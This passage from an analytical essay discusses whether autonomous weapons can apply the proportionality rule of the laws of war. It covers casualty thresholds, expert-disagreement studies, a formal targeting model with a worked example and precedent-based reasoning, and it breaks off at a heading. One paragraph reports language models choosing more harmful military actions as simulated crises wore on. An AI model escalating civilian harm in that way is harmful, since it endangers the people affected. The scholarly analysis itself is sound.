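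Casualty forecasts can be recalibrated because investigators can often find out whether a forecast of ten deaths was right. Counting the dead cannot show whether ten deaths were "excessive". Better data will therefore improve one input to the proportionality test, the casualty estimate, but will not show how many deaths would be excessive.

### Casualty thresholds

Some militaries set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air planners needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Such limits, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, became common in the later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, and officials and campaigners have since discussed what should replace them, according to Defense Daily.

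A robot could easily apply a cut-off value, but it would not be applying the law. The value determines who must approve a strike, and it counts only expected civilian deaths, whereas the treaty compares civilian harm with military advantage. If the value is 10, a strike that would kill nine civilians to destroy one supply truck falls below it, although the harm is almost certainly excessive. A strike that would kill twelve to stop a missile aimed at a city exceeds it but may well be lawful. Arkin's governor came closer to the legal test, because its limit depended on military necessity.

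Researchers have also used casualty values to compare language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions, each with an assigned civilian casualty value. The actions LLaMA 3.1 chose had an average value of 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. These models are now old, but the rise is a reason to test their successors over many turns. Like a cut-off value, the measure shows how much harm a model tolerated but not whether the military gain justified it.

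A model can also identify the rule without being able to apply it. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. This answer restates the law, so a model can select it without determining whether 15 deaths are too many.

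### The 200-metre standard

An international court once tried to use a numerical standard to judge artillery attacks. In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from Serb forces and shelled several towns, including Knin. Prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia charged General Ante Gotovina and others with unlawful attacks on civilians. The judges had to infer the gunners' targets from the craters.

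In its 2011 judgment, the trial chamber treated any shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at that target. It regarded shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. The chamber convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

The appeals chamber rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012. It found that the trial judges had not linked the figure to any evidence they had heard. It also found that they had not explained why one margin should apply to every target in four towns, although an artillery shell's accuracy varies with conditions such as wind and temperature. The chamber acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač, by three votes to two.

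The standard mainly concerned distinction, since the judges used it to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets. But the trial chamber also found that it had been disproportionate to shell an apartment building where the Serb leader Milan Martić was believed to be. The appeals chamber objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage and had made no findings about the resulting casualties or damage.

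The appeals chamber's objection was narrower than the general warning against numbers that the case is sometimes taken to be. Engineers can measure how widely a particular gun scatters its shells at a particular range, and a robot could use a different margin for each gun and range. But no such measurement can determine how many neighbours an attacker may endanger in order to kill a political leader.

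### Asking experts for a number

A committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal's prosecutor had faced this problem earlier. In its 2000 report, it doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weights to military advantage and civilian harm. It also expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases. The committee proposed using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, and expected that such commanders would often agree when harm was clearly disproportionate.

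One of the attacks the committee reviewed was NATO's strike on the Serbian state television building in Belgrade. The committee estimated that between 10 and 17 people died and noted that the station was back on the air within hours. It concluded that if the building was a legitimate target, the casualties were high but not clearly disproportionate. Because it used the qualifier "clearly", the committee did not have to say how many deaths would have been too many.

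In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how far experts agree. Their 1,483 participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American or Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. About 70% of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation.

Participants read about a country that was fighting off an unjustified invasion and had a brief chance to attack one of two targets. The targets were the enemy's general headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, and a relatively small air base, one of three, which had only tactical value. Both were next to densely populated areas. Because people often confuse proportionality with necessity, the researchers stipulated that no less harmful method would achieve the same result.

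Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, accept almost any number of civilian deaths, name the highest acceptable number, or decline to give a reasoned answer. To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the targets and whether they described the attack as past or future. They also told some participants that about 30 civilians would die or had died.

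The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, while the public divided fairly evenly between those answers and naming a number. On average, the experts allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle requires. But the numbers they named varied widely. The table gives the figures Statman and colleagues published for participants who named a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

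| Group | Headquarters: median deaths allowed | Middle half | Air base: median deaths allowed | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| US public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

Even in the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest limit for the headquarters was ten times the lowest. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more. American academics and officers tended to give higher numbers than their foreign counterparts, and the Americans' answers varied more.

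The researchers also set a fairly lenient standard of agreement, that the middle half of the answers should span no more than the median. No national group of experts met it for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a span 1.15 times the median for the headquarters. The American officers' span for the same target was 5.43 times the median. Mentioning 30 deaths affected the answers of the academics and the public, and the order of the targets affected those of the academics. The researchers found neither effect among the officers.

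The headline figures don't show that only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers named a number for the headquarters. The others rejected the target, chose an extreme or gave no figure, so nobody knows how widely the answers would have varied if everyone had named one. The scenarios described the military advantage only in words. Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to this, since two people who agree on how many lives a given advantage is worth may still disagree about how much the loss of a headquarters would hurt the enemy.

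The closest follow-up, *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025), reported six studies of the public, rather than experts, in Israel and the United States. People on the right consistently accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left, even when the warring countries were fictitious. In the last study, the researchers changed what participants believed others in their political camp thought about civilian casualties. This did not change how many civilian deaths the participants themselves would accept, according to Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*.

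### What the disagreement means for a machine

One conclusion is that there is no number to program. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be", he says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Some of the same researchers argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

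The experiment supports this view because the experts disagreed even though they understood the principle and responded to the target's value. Further expertise of the kinds tested did not bring their answers together. But disagreement alone doesn't prove that there is no right answer, and the experts may agree about more than the table suggests. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think that experts can reliably recognise extreme cases, and that the drafters of the treaty may have chosen the word "excessive" with only those cases in mind. If so, a machine would need to recognise grossly disproportionate attacks but would not need an exact limit for other cases.

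The same results can support the opposite conclusion, that a fixed rule would be better than human judgment. If an army programmed a limit of 50 deaths for attacks on a certain kind of air base, the limit would be the same whoever was on duty, even if someone had just mentioned the number 30. Outsiders could also criticise the limit if it were published, which is difficult when it exists only in an officer's head.

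Another, smaller benefit of consistency is that a program could apply the law's presumption of civilian status every time. *What I don't know can hurt you*, by Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, reports five experiments in which participants decided whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target and kill a bystander. More than twice as many endorsed the bombing when they didn't know who the bystander was as when he was an innocent civilian.

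Still, a fixed limit would make decisions only as consistent as the other inputs. An officer who wanted to approve a strike could exaggerate the value of the target, and the program would multiply the exaggerated value by its fixed coefficient. A bad coefficient would also do more damage than one bad officer, because every weapon with the same software would repeat the mistake. And before a program could apply a limit consistently, someone would have to make a political choice between the American and Israeli figures, or between the left's and the right's.

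A designer could avoid part of the dispute by setting a limit so low that almost every expert would accept it. About a quarter of the academics who named a number would consider even 15 deaths too many for the air base. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan warn that holding fire in every doubtful case can also have morally bad results, such as leaving a country's own civilians exposed to attack. They suggest that states might adopt such a policy only in conflicts that do not threaten their existence.

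Amichai Cohen, another Israeli law professor, thinks people who look for a number misunderstand the rule. He thinks its main purpose is to make attackers gather intelligence, plan carefully, warn civilians where possible and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attacker had also failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. It is easier to write a checklist for many of the duties Cohen describes than to calculate whether harm is excessive. But a commander who completes every item and then knowingly kills two hundred civilians to destroy a truck has still broken the rule as the treaty states it.

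### A model of the whole decision

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) is the most complete attempt to put proportionality into a program for autonomous weapons. Zurek and his colleagues start from the procedure that NATO commanders use to select targets and weapons, identify the legal tests in it, and assign each test to a separate software module. They have not built a weapon, and they do not say how engineers should implement each module.

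The model has two main variables, military advantage (MA) and incidental harm to civilians (IH). An "option" is a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. The table shows how an option moves through the model.

| Step | What happens | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Set the minimum results that would make an attack worthwhile | The commander |
| Options | List the available attacks | Planning software, which the model assumes exists |
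| Distinction | Remove attacks aimed at civilians or other protected targets | Recognition software, which the model also assumes exists |
| Prediction | List the likely results of each attack, with probabilities | A prediction module |
| Evaluation | Score each result for MA and for its effect on civilians | A formula, or a system trained on human scores |
| Legal and other tests | Remove attacks that fail any test | Explicit, coded rules |
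| Ranking | Put the remaining attacks in order of MA | Coded rule |

Zurek and colleagues allow machine learning for perceiving, predicting and evaluating, but insist on explicit rules for the legal tests, so that investigators can see which test an attack passed or failed. They justify the difference by comparing the machine with a commander. Any commander can explain why five civilian deaths are better than ten, but few could explain exactly how much worse it is to destroy a museum full of art than a hotel with guests inside. The law does not require them to if their overall judgement is reasonable.

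The software weights the score of each possible result by its probability. If P(r) is the probability of result r, then:

Expected MA = sum over all r of P(r) × MA(r)

It calculates expected harm in the same way. Three tests then compare the two quantities. Kwik and colleagues state them in their simplest form:

- **Choice of target (Article 57(3)).** If two targets offer a similar MA, attack the one with the lower IH.
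- **Proportionality.** An attack is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage.
- **Minimisation.** Choose the attack with the lowest IH / MA.

An attack must also meet the commander's goals and comply with treaties on particular weapons. If no attack passes all five tests, the weapon does not fire.

Zurek and colleagues include the coefficient that Sulitzeanu-Kenan said nobody could supply, calling it p, but they give it no value. They consider evaluating harm and advantage the main difficulty, and balancing them easier to formalise. The balancing formula is easy to write, at one line long, but the experiment suggests that choosing p would be at least as controversial as scoring a headquarters.

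### One attack, worked through

The following example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. An ammunition depot stands beside a busy market. Human annotators have rated the military advantage of destroying it at 60 points out of 100. Harm includes only expected civilian deaths, p is 0.1 (one expected death for every ten points), and the commander wants an expected advantage of at least 40. There is only one target and no relevant weapons treaty, so those two tests do not matter.

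For a large bomb at night, the software predicts an 80% chance of destroying the depot, so the expected advantage is 0.8 × 60 = 48. It gives a 75% chance that two civilians will die and a 25% chance that six will, so the expected number of deaths is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

| Attack | Chance of success | Expected MA | Expected deaths | IH / MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at midday | 90% | 54 | 12 | 0.222 |
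| Large bomb at night | 80% | 48 | 3 | 0.063 |
| Small missile at night | 30% | 18 | 0.5 | 0.028 |

The midday bomb fails the proportionality test because 0.222 is more than 0.1. The missile passes easily but falls short of the commander's minimum of 40 points. The night bomb meets both requirements, so it looks like the obvious choice.

If the tests run in parallel on the full list of attacks, as Zurek and colleagues permit, the night bomb fails too. Only the attack with the lowest ratio, the missile, passes the minimisation test. But the missile fails on the commander's goals, so no attack passes every test and the weapon holds fire. To select the night bomb, the software would have to remove attacks that miss the commander's goals before finding the lowest ratio. This is closer to the law as Kwik and colleagues describe it, since a commander need not choose a gentler method that sacrifices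 too much of the advantage. Each formula is reasonable separately, but whether the weapon attacks the depot depends on the order in which the software applies them.

Small changes to the inputs also reverse the result, even with the tests in the better order:

- If p were 0.05, the night bomb would be unlawful.
- If the annotators had given the depot 30 points, the night bomb's ratio would double to 0.125 and it would again fail.
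- Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the ammunition explodes and kills 100 more people in a shelter. That adds two expected deaths and raises the ratio to 0.104, just over the limit. But the model lets designers exclude results that have no "reasonable chance" of occurring. If they set that threshold at 5%, the software would ignore the shelter and approve the attack.

The experts' disagreement could also reverse the software's result in the example. If the academics agreed about the value of the headquarters, a tenfold range in the deaths they allowed would imply a tenfold range in p. The software would forbid both bombs if p were 0.03 but classify both as proportionate if p were 0.3.

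Zurek and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the law accepts any reasonable balance, so nobody has to find a single correct value of p. A state could choose a value within the reasonable range and take responsibility for it. That would be enough to program a lawful test, provided the range is narrower than the experiment suggests or the state picks a value near the cautious end. The formula would still make two assumptions that the treaty does not state: that twice the advantage always justifies twice the deaths, and that a 1% chance of killing 300 people is no worse than the certainty of killing three.

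In the model, the commander still sets the goals, decides which tests to delegate, and remains legally responsible for the attack. He must know how reliable the weapon is and how it is likely to behave where he sends it. The people who label the training data also influence the result, but Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this indirect influence counts as human control.

Because the modules are separate, a commander can delegate some tests and keep others. Zurek and colleagues give the example of a drone that only minimises harm. If two ways of destroying the depot are equally likely to work, and one would kill three people and the other twelve, the drone needs only a good forecast of the deaths to choose correctly, not a value for p. The commander would still have to decide whether destroying the depot is worth three lives.

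## Reasoning from past cases instead of complete rules

A commander deciding whether destroying a depot justifies killing three people has no agreed formula for weighing one against the other. But he may know that military lawyers once approved an attack on a smaller depot even though they expected it to kill five people. That precedent gives him a good argument for this attack without requiring him to define "excessive". Moralists and judges have reasoned this way for centuries, and since the 1980s computer scientists have written programs that carry out part of this reasoning. A robot that could reason this way would have guidance even without a rule for every case.

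### Casuistry

Casuistry is moral reasoning that decides new cases by comparing them with settled ones. A casuist who wants to know when killing is justified might begin with a man who kills an attacker to save his own life. Almost everyone judges this case the same way, which makes it a paradigm. The casuist then changes the circumstances, so that the attacker has already dropped his knife, or has only come to steal a cow. Jonsen (1991), in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, calls this arrangement of cases a taxonomy and holds that a new case's similarities to the paradigm and differences from it should determine the verdict.

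The bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin had revived the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked for a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. They noticed that its members, who held different religious and philosophical views, mostly agreed about particular experiments but disagreed when they explained why. If that is typical, a robot's designers may find it easier to collect verdicts than principles. They can't count on this in war, though, because the experts in Statman and colleagues' study disagreed widely even about particular attacks.

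The "abuse" in the title refers to the method's bad reputation, which comes largely from Blaise Pascal. In the 1650s he ridiculed Jesuit confessors who could find a comparison that made almost any sin look acceptable. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* lists a milder version of his complaint among five standard objections, which is that a casuist who starts from a different paradigm may reach a different conclusion. For example, a van carrying both wounded men and mortar shells looks protected if we compare it with an ambulance, but looks like a target if we compare it with a supply truck.

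### Walzer and the man in the bath

Michael Walzer, the best-known modern thinker to reason about the ethics of war from past cases, published *Just and Unjust Wars* in 1977. In *Walzer and War*, Parsons and Wilson (2020) credit him with reviving the just war tradition almost single-handedly. West Point required cadets to read *Just and Unjust Wars* for most of the forty years before 2020, so many American officers have studied the ethics of war through Walzer's historical cases.

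Walzer puts aside the question of where morality comes from. According to Boyle, Walzer's method is to take norms that people already accept and apply them to practical cases. The cases can also show that people have misunderstood a norm, or test how widely it applies.

One group of cases comes from Walzer, who collected five stories about what he calls naked soldiers. In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves was sniping from a hidden position when he saw a German soldier bathing behind enemy lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers.

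The law gives a clear answer in all five cases. A soldier who is bathing has not surrendered and isn't wounded, so the enemy may shoot him. Walzer uses the stories to ask why soldiers who accept this rule hesitate to use it, and what gives anyone the right to kill a man who is no danger at that moment. He does not argue for a new rule that protects bathers. In the extract that the Open University reproduces, he observes that soldiers often write in letters and memoirs that the man in the opposite trench is as blameless as they are. Walzer concludes that soldiers lose their immunity because fighting has made them dangerous, although they remain people like those who shoot at them. Some later philosophers think the traditional rule survives the example of the bather, while others think armies should restrict attacks on soldiers much more than they do.

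A program that learned from such stories would need an outcome for each one, but Graves's story has two, his own and his sergeant's. The program would also need to know which details mattered. Orwell wrote that the trousers were part of his reason for not shooting, but an engineer would be unlikely to list trousers as a relevant feature. Luban, in *Prefaces and Postscripts*, contrasts Walzer's historical cases with the imaginary "toy" cases of analytic philosophers, and argues that they serve different purposes. A toy case contains only the details its inventor chose, and any case in a computer's memory, even a historical one, likewise contains only the details someone chose to record.

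Boyle thinks casuistry gives too little guidance in extreme situations for which no moral norms exist. Walzer weighs consequences in such situations, most famously in discussing whether Britain could justify bombing German cities while it faced defeat by the Nazis. Boyle objects that such exceptions weaken the rest of morality. A robot can avoid such decisions more easily than a government can, because it can hold fire and ask someone.

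### Precedent in international law

Common-law courts, such as those of England and most American states, must generally follow higher courts' earlier decisions. But theorists disagree about whether reasoning from precedent differs from applying rules, and about why precedents should carry any weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*.

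International courts have no general duty of this sort. Under the statute of the International Court of Justice, the court's decisions bind only the parties to a dispute, and only in that dispute. The statute lists judicial decisions as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law, after treaties, custom and general principles. International judges still cite earlier judgments often and usually explain why they depart from them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in 2000, when its appeals chamber decided that it would normally follow its own past rulings and that trial chambers had to follow them. The chamber's judgment in General Gotovina's case therefore carried authority inside the tribunal, but an American targeting officer has no duty to obey it.

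Past cases still guide lawyers when a treaty doesn't settle a question, as in the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment on targeted killings. Human rights groups had asked the court to stop the army from killing suspected militants in the occupied territories. The court ruled on 13 December 2006 (Keller and Forowicz, 2008). In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch summarize customary law as neither prohibiting all such killings nor permitting them all.

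Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, had to decide when a civilian takes a "direct part" in hostilities. He found no agreed definition, so he started with the clearest examples. A civilian who sells food or medicine to fighters keeps his protection, but one who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it loses his. Barak saw a grey area between a person who joins in one attack and then breaks with the group and a regular fighter who is resting before the next attack. He thought cases in that area could be settled only by examining each one.

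The court also required the military to examine each case before an attack and an independent investigation to examine it afterwards, subject to review by the court. This procedure does much of what a complete definition would have had to do, but it produces few precedents by itself, because the judges ruled on a policy and did not decide whether any particular killing was lawful. Barak's food seller and ammunition driver are illustrations, without casualty estimates or intelligence reports.

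### Programs that compare cases

Kevin Ashley built HYPO, the first influential program of this kind, at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. It dealt with American disputes over trade secrets. A user described a new dispute, and HYPO searched its memory for past cases with the same features. It then cited a precedent for one side, answered for the other side by pointing out a difference between the cases or citing a counterexample, and replied for the first side. HYPO could also suggest hypothetical changes that would strengthen or weaken a case, but it did not decide who should win.

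Researchers in this field describe a case by its factors, meaning facts that favour one side or the other. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) writes one real trade-secret case, *Yokana*, like this:

F7 ∧ F10 ∧ F16 ∧ ¬Pla

F7 means that an employee took product information to a new employer, which favours the plaintiff, the firm that sued. F10 means that the firm had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and F16 that others could work out the secret from the product. Both favour the defendant. The last symbol means that the plaintiff lost. If another firm sues in similar circumstances but has not disclosed its secrets to outsiders, its lawyers will point out that F10 is absent.

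Bruce McLaren, who worked with Ashley, applied the idea to ethics. His program Truth-Teller compared pairs of stories about whether someone should tell the truth, and listed the reasons they shared and the reasons that distinguished them. A later program, SIROCCO, drew on the published decisions of an American engineering society's ethics board. The society's code requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount", a word about as precise as "excessive". SIROCCO contained no definition of it. Given a new case, the program retrieved parts of the code and past decisions that were probably relevant. McLaren called this defining principles "extensionally", by the cases to which the board had applied them. Neither program gave a verdict, because McLaren thought people should make the final decision.

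In 2006 Marcello Guarini went further towards a verdict by training a small neural network on short descriptions of people who killed someone or let someone die, with their motives and the results. He labelled each case acceptable or unacceptable, so killing in self-defence was acceptable while killing for money was not. The network could then classify cases it had not seen, although Guarini had given it no moral principle. But it could not revise its verdicts on old cases, as people do, often after noticing that they have judged two similar ones differently. Guarini doubted that anyone could make such revisions sensibly without some use of principles. The network could also represent only the actors, acts, motives and consequences in Guarini's vocabulary, so it could not have reacted to the trousers either.

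### Horty's ordering of reasons

Guarini's network gave no readable account of why one case resembled another. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has a formal theory of precedent that supplies one. It builds on *Do precedents create rules?* (Lamond 2005), which argues that they do not. If they did, Lamond argues, it would be hard to explain why later courts may "distinguish" a precedent, or decline to follow it because the new case differs in some important way. He thinks a precedent records one court's decision on the balance of reasons before it, which later courts must treat as correct.

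In Horty's version, called the reason model, a precedent has three parts. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) lists them as the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, which consists of those factors for the winning side that the judge considered sufficient. Each precedent ranks its reason above the factors on the losing side:

Losing factors < Reason

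A reason that outweighs several factors together also outweighs any of them alone, and it still outweighs them when combined with further factors that favor the same side. A new decision is permissible as long as it doesn't reverse how earlier decisions rank any two reasons.

Suppose an army's legal panel reviews attacks on trucks and records four factors. The factors in favour of an attack are that the truck is carrying ammunition (Ammunition) and that it is on its way to guns that are shelling a town (Guns). The factors against are that a civilian is driving (Driver) and that a passenger is wounded (Wounded).

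The first truck carries ammunition and has a civilian driver. The panel holds that it is a lawful target because of its cargo:

{Driver} < {Ammunition}

A second truck has the same cargo and the same kind of driver, but it is also heading for the guns. No added factor counts against the attack, so the panel must approve it. A refusal could rest only on the driver, which would rank {Driver} above {Ammunition, Guns}, and therefore above {Ammunition} alone. That would contradict the first decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls this *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a case at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent must come out the same way.

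The third truck is not heading for the guns, but it has a wounded passenger. The panel is free to approve, since the ammunition might outweigh the driver and the passenger together. It is also free to refuse, because it has never compared ammunition with a wounded passenger. Suppose it refuses on account of the passenger:

{Ammunition} < {Wounded}

The panel has now distinguished the first case without overruling it. Its past decisions again leave open how to treat a fourth truck, which has all four factors. This time the panel approves because the ammunition will otherwise reach the guns.

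Nine combinations have at least one factor on each side. The last column shows how many of them the panel's decisions have settled.

| Truck | Factors for attack | Factors against | Decision | New ranking | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ammunition | Driver | Lawful | {Driver} < {Ammunition} | 2 of 9 |
| 2 | Ammunition, Guns | Driver | Lawful (the panel had no choice) | None | 2 of 9 |
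| 3 | Ammunition | Driver, Wounded | Unlawful | {Ammunition} < {Wounded} | 4 of 9 |
| 4 | Ammunition, Guns | Driver, Wounded | Lawful | {Driver, Wounded} < {Ammunition, Guns} | 6 of 9 |

In all three open combinations, the truck is heading for the guns without ammunition, perhaps carrying bread for the gunners. The panel has never decided whether the destination alone is enough. A real panel might decide any of these cases differently, and a lawyer would want to know far more about the passenger. The example is meant to show that the panel's past decisions limit how it can decide most truck cases, even though it never wrote a rule about trucks.

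The reason the panel gives for a decision affects which other cases it also decides. The panel refused the third attack because of the passenger alone, so it has also ruled out attacking an ammunition truck with a wounded passenger and a soldier at the wheel, perhaps without noticing. If it had cited the driver and the passenger together, that case would still be undecided.

This structure answers two traditional complaints about casuistry. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* also lists the objection that casuists can't state the grounds for their conclusions, but here every precedent comes with its reason. The structure also prevents anyone from choosing a convenient paradigm and ignoring the rest, because a new decision has to be consistent with every recorded case.

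Horty has extended the model to features that come in degrees, which would make it useful for proportionality. Suppose a panel has approved an attack on a headquarters with 20 expected civilian deaths and refused an otherwise identical one with 200. It must then approve the same attack at 15 and refuse it at 250, but it could decide either way at anything from 21 to 199. Each decision within that range would narrow it, without anyone having to specify a coefficient.

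### From courts to machines

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty, with Eric Pacuit, have proposed the reason model as a way to give machines norms. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) includes Canavotto's summary of the project, in which she describes a body of norms that many people can build piece by piece in response to particular circumstances. Her example is a robot childminder. Parents could not write a complete household code before switching it on, but they could settle disputes over bedtime and television as they arose. If one parent lets a nine-year-old stay up, the robot can apply that decision to later evenings. When a child who hasn't finished his homework makes the same request, somebody has to decide again. The resulting ordering combines both parents' priorities.

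A related Austrian project, AXAIS, aims to translate large sets of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that machines can use and explain. The WWTF, a Viennese research fund, names Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis as the project's leaders. The fund expects the method to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as case-based reasoning does.

Reasoning from past cases suits homes and roads better than battlefields. Parents make several decisions a day, quickly find out whether they were sensible, and can correct a household robot soon afterwards. A wrong decision usually means a child loses an hour's sleep. When an armed robot faced a case that earlier ones didn't settle, there might be nobody available to ask, and any correction would come too late to help the people it had harmed.

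### Finding enough reliable cases

International courts have judged few attacks in the detail the model needs. Most war-crimes trials have concerned prisoners, camps and massacres, where nobody disputes that the victims were protected. Armies have far more material in their own targeting files, but they keep most of it secret. In 2021 *The New York Times* published more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, which it obtained through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits.

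An army could train its robots on its own case files, but outsiders would then be unable to check the precedents. An army that rarely investigates its attacks will also have many records of attacks that someone approved and hardly any of attacks that someone later condemned. In Horty's model, approvals alone can only rank reasons for attacking above reasons against, so each added approval would either leave the robot's readiness to fire unchanged or increase it. The imbalance would be worse if the army counted every unprosecuted attack as one that had been found lawful.

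A case can be hard to record even after a thorough inquiry. In 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh, killing him and at least 13 civilians. An Israeli commission found in 2011 that the harm had been disproportionate, but it blamed faulty intelligence because the planners had expected far fewer civilians. The law judges attackers by what they could foresee, so the record would have to list the planners' estimate next to the verdict on their decision. If it listed the actual deaths beside "no crime", every robot with access to the file would learn that killing 13 civilians for one commander is acceptable.

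Different authorities will also decide similar cases differently. Suppose a second country's court rules, contrary to the panel's first decision, that attacking an ammunition truck with a civilian driver is unlawful even when the truck is heading for the guns. If a robot has both decisions on file and encounters an ordinary ammunition truck with a civilian driver, it must classify the attack as lawful under one precedent and unlawful under the other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* presents a conflict with the same structure. Domestic lawyers can often resolve such a conflict by following the higher court or the more recent decision. States at war have no common superior court, so an allied force would have to agree in advance whose decisions count, or have its robots treat every contradiction as an open case.

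### Who may decide an open case

A robot that fires only when precedent requires it to classify the attack as lawful will hold fire in open cases and refer them to a person. That person needs the authority to decide, and under this model the decision binds others. A lieutenant who is the first to encounter an ammunition truck with a wounded passenger could settle the matter for every robot in the army. If he approved the attack, a more careful lawyer who faced the same combination a week later would have to follow his decision or overrule it.

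The Israeli court's division of work suggests a remedy. An officer's answer to the robot's question could apply to just that attack, and enter the shared record only after an independent investigation confirmed it. This would slow the record's growth considerably, but that seems preferable to letting a tired officer change the record without review.

Even good decision-makers can contradict each other when they decide cases at nearly the same time. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that a court can't treat a case from the same day or week as binding, because it may not yet have been able to read the reasons. In a large air campaign, officers in different places might decide dozens of open cases in an afternoon and produce contradictions that none of them could have avoided.

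### Rules that return as factors

Horty proved that the reason model is equivalent to a familiar view of precedent on which courts make rules. On that view, a later court may narrow an earlier rule as long as the narrower rule still supports the decisions that relied on it. The panel's first decision amounts to the rule "attack ammunition trucks", its third adds "unless there is a wounded passenger", and its fourth limits that exception. In *Supporting the Reason Model*, Horty (2025) still prefers to speak of reasons, partly because this separates distinguishing a precedent from overruling it more clearly. A robot that reasons from cases is therefore still governed by rules, but people can write them gradually as they decide specific cases, instead of all at once beforehand.

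A machine that reasons from past cases doesn't need a rule for every case before anyone can use it, as long as it recognises when past cases leave a new one open, and stops there.

The robot can distinguish cases only by the factors on its list. If the panel's engineers had not thought of passengers, the system would have recorded the third truck as Ammunition and Driver, an exact match for the first, and the robot would have followed that precedent and fired. Leaving out a factor against attack has the same effect as leaving a prohibition out of Arkin's governor.

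Leaving out a factor in favour of attack can be just as dangerous. In a rule-based system, a missing obligation only makes the weapon fire less often. But if the engineers had omitted Guns, the software would have recorded the fourth decision as approval to attack any ammunition truck with a wounded passenger. It would have detected the problem only because this approval contradicted the third decision, which was a refusal. Without that refusal, the robot would have attacked trucks that were taking shells to a warehouse a hundred miles from the fighting. A case-based weapon therefore needs a complete list of factors both for and against attack, or at least every factor that would have changed somebody's decision.

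A longer list of factors creates many more combinations to settle. If the panel adds the truck's nearness to a market as another factor against attack, the number of combinations rises from 9 to 21, and the four decisions settle only 8 of them. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million combinations. One decision can settle many of them, but the robot would still spend much of its early service asking for advice.

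The robot also needs a way to test whether each factor is present. For example, it has to find out whether the man under the blanket is wounded, and "wounded" is as open-textured as any word in a treaty. In principle, the panel could settle that word by precedent too, treating bandages, stillness and blood as factors for or against calling someone wounded. Horty thinks people apply vague words in much this way. But the chain of factors would still have to end in something a sensor detects, as Hart's chain of definitions does.

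A designer might try to make up for the robot's short list of factors by adding a catch-all factor against attack, which applies whenever something is present that the list doesn't mention. Taken literally, this would make every truck an open case, because every truck has a colour, a number plate and its own pattern of rust. The robot would have to tell irrelevant features like rust from those it should report, like a bandage. A language model could suggest which unlisted features deserve a person's attention, but the robot couldn't learn the difference from the record of past cases, because the engineers who compiled it left out both kinds.

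## The argument that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules

Several philosophers argue that no set of rules, however long, could identify every attack that the law permits but that many soldiers would refuse to carry out. Because their objection concerns morality, it would stand even if lawyers settled every disputed word in the laws of war and engineers built a robot that applied the result without error. The robot would still sometimes encounter such an attack.

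### Why nobody has found the rules

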